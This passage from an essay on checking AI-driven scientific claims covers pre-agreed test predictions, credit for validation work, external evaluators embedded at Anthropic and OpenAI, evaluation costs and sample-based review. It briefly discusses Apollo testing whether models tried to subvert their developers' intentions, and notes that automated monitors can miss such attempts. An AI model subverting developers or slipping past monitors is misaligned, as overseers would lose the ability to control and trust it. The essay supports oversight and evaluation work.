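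The dispute between Webb's team and Lewis and Mitchell over GPT-3 and analogies would have suited this method. They could have decided beforehand whether to let the model run code and agreed to include alterations that need no counting, such as moving the gap in a grid of digits, instead of arguing afterwards about whether the invented alphabets tested counting. Webb's team would have predicted that the model would do about as well as before, and Lewis and Mitchell that it would do clearly worse.

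In 2025, a consortium of consciousness researchers published a test of two leading theories with 256 participants, using predictions that supporters of each theory had agreed to in advance. Some important predictions of both theories failed. Neither side gave up its theory, but supporters could no longer say that a critic had misunderstood what it predicted.

The method doesn't work if the opponents can't agree on any result that would count against their views. Maudlin, for instance, would not accept any purely behavioural test result as proof of intelligence. He and a defender of AGI could still jointly design a test of a narrower claim, such as that a model solves unfamiliar problems.

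### Credit for checking

Few researchers build a career on checking other people's results. Altmeyer and colleagues propose rewarding specific contributions, including negative results, instead of authorship alone. Many journals already ask authors to state who did what. One of the 14 roles in CRediT, a common scheme for this, is validation, which covers checking that results can be reproduced.

Such a statement would have helped in the enzyme case by listing who chose the databases, wrote the prompts, selected the leads and did the experiments. Readers could then have judged the phrase "mostly on its own" for themselves. For the mathematics manuscripts, it could credit the people who find errors and those who trace a result to earlier papers.

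Crediting someone for validation in a list of roles will do little for their career if universities continue to hire people for the number of papers they have written. Rewards for negative results also need to be selective, because anyone can produce thousands of failures by giving a model hopeless tasks. The valuable failures are those that contradict a well-known claim.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

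On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic, with access like that of its own staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

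Anthropic has kept much of its promise with one evaluator. Reuters reported on 15 October, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons section of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

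OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get employee-level access. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It can report unfavourable findings, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

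Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. If Apollo read 300 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still be about 1%, or about 10,000 attempts in a million sessions. Automated monitoring could cover far more sessions, but Apollo would then have to check how often the monitor misses an attempt.

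None of these arrangements was designed to check scientific discoveries. METR might be able to find out whether Anthropic's training data included user transcripts, but it can't search customers' conversations for Mestre's findings, so Mestre would have to supply his own conversations.

### Cost, delay and dependence

Outside checks cost money. Running GPT-6 Astra once on ARC-AGI-3 at one level of effort cost up to about $26,000, and paying people is often more expensive. A specialist who spent two weeks on each of the 719 remaining mathematics manuscripts would need nearly 28 years to read them all. Some are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

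A check also takes time, but the company doesn't always have to hold back the result until it is finished. It can publish the work and claim only what others have confirmed so far. Someone found the sign error in the mathematics manuscripts within a day of publication, which is a point in favour of releasing them. The problem with OpenAI's release was that it presented checked and unchecked results together.

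Testing a model can spoil the test for later use. If evaluators send secret items to a model on the company's computers, the company may be able to record them. Evaluators can replace the items after each use, ask the company to promise not to record them, or run the model on their own machines, which few companies would allow with their best models. Secrecy also makes it harder for others to find faulty items like those in SWE-bench Verified. A second group could inspect a random sample of the items in private.

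The evaluators' dependence on the laboratories is harder to fix, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Communication between evaluators and laboratory staff can also be difficult. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

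An evaluator that depends on its client can still report true findings, and if it publishes criticism of that client, readers have some reason to trust it. A favourable report from an evaluator that needs both the client's money and its permission to publish is much weaker evidence. Funding evaluations from a common pool, and having someone other than the laboratory choose the evaluator, would remove most of this problem. But independence can't make up for a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

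For many claims, checking a random sample provides most of the credibility of a full review with a fraction of the work. Suppose specialists drew 30 of the 372 groups of mathematics results at random and found no serious error in the main proof of any. The 95% upper bound on the share with such errors would be about 9.5%, or 35 groups. At two weeks per proof, the checking would take 60 person-weeks, so 30 people could finish it in two weeks. Buzzard's 30 manuscripts can't be used as this sample because he chose them for their subject and mainly judged whether they mattered.
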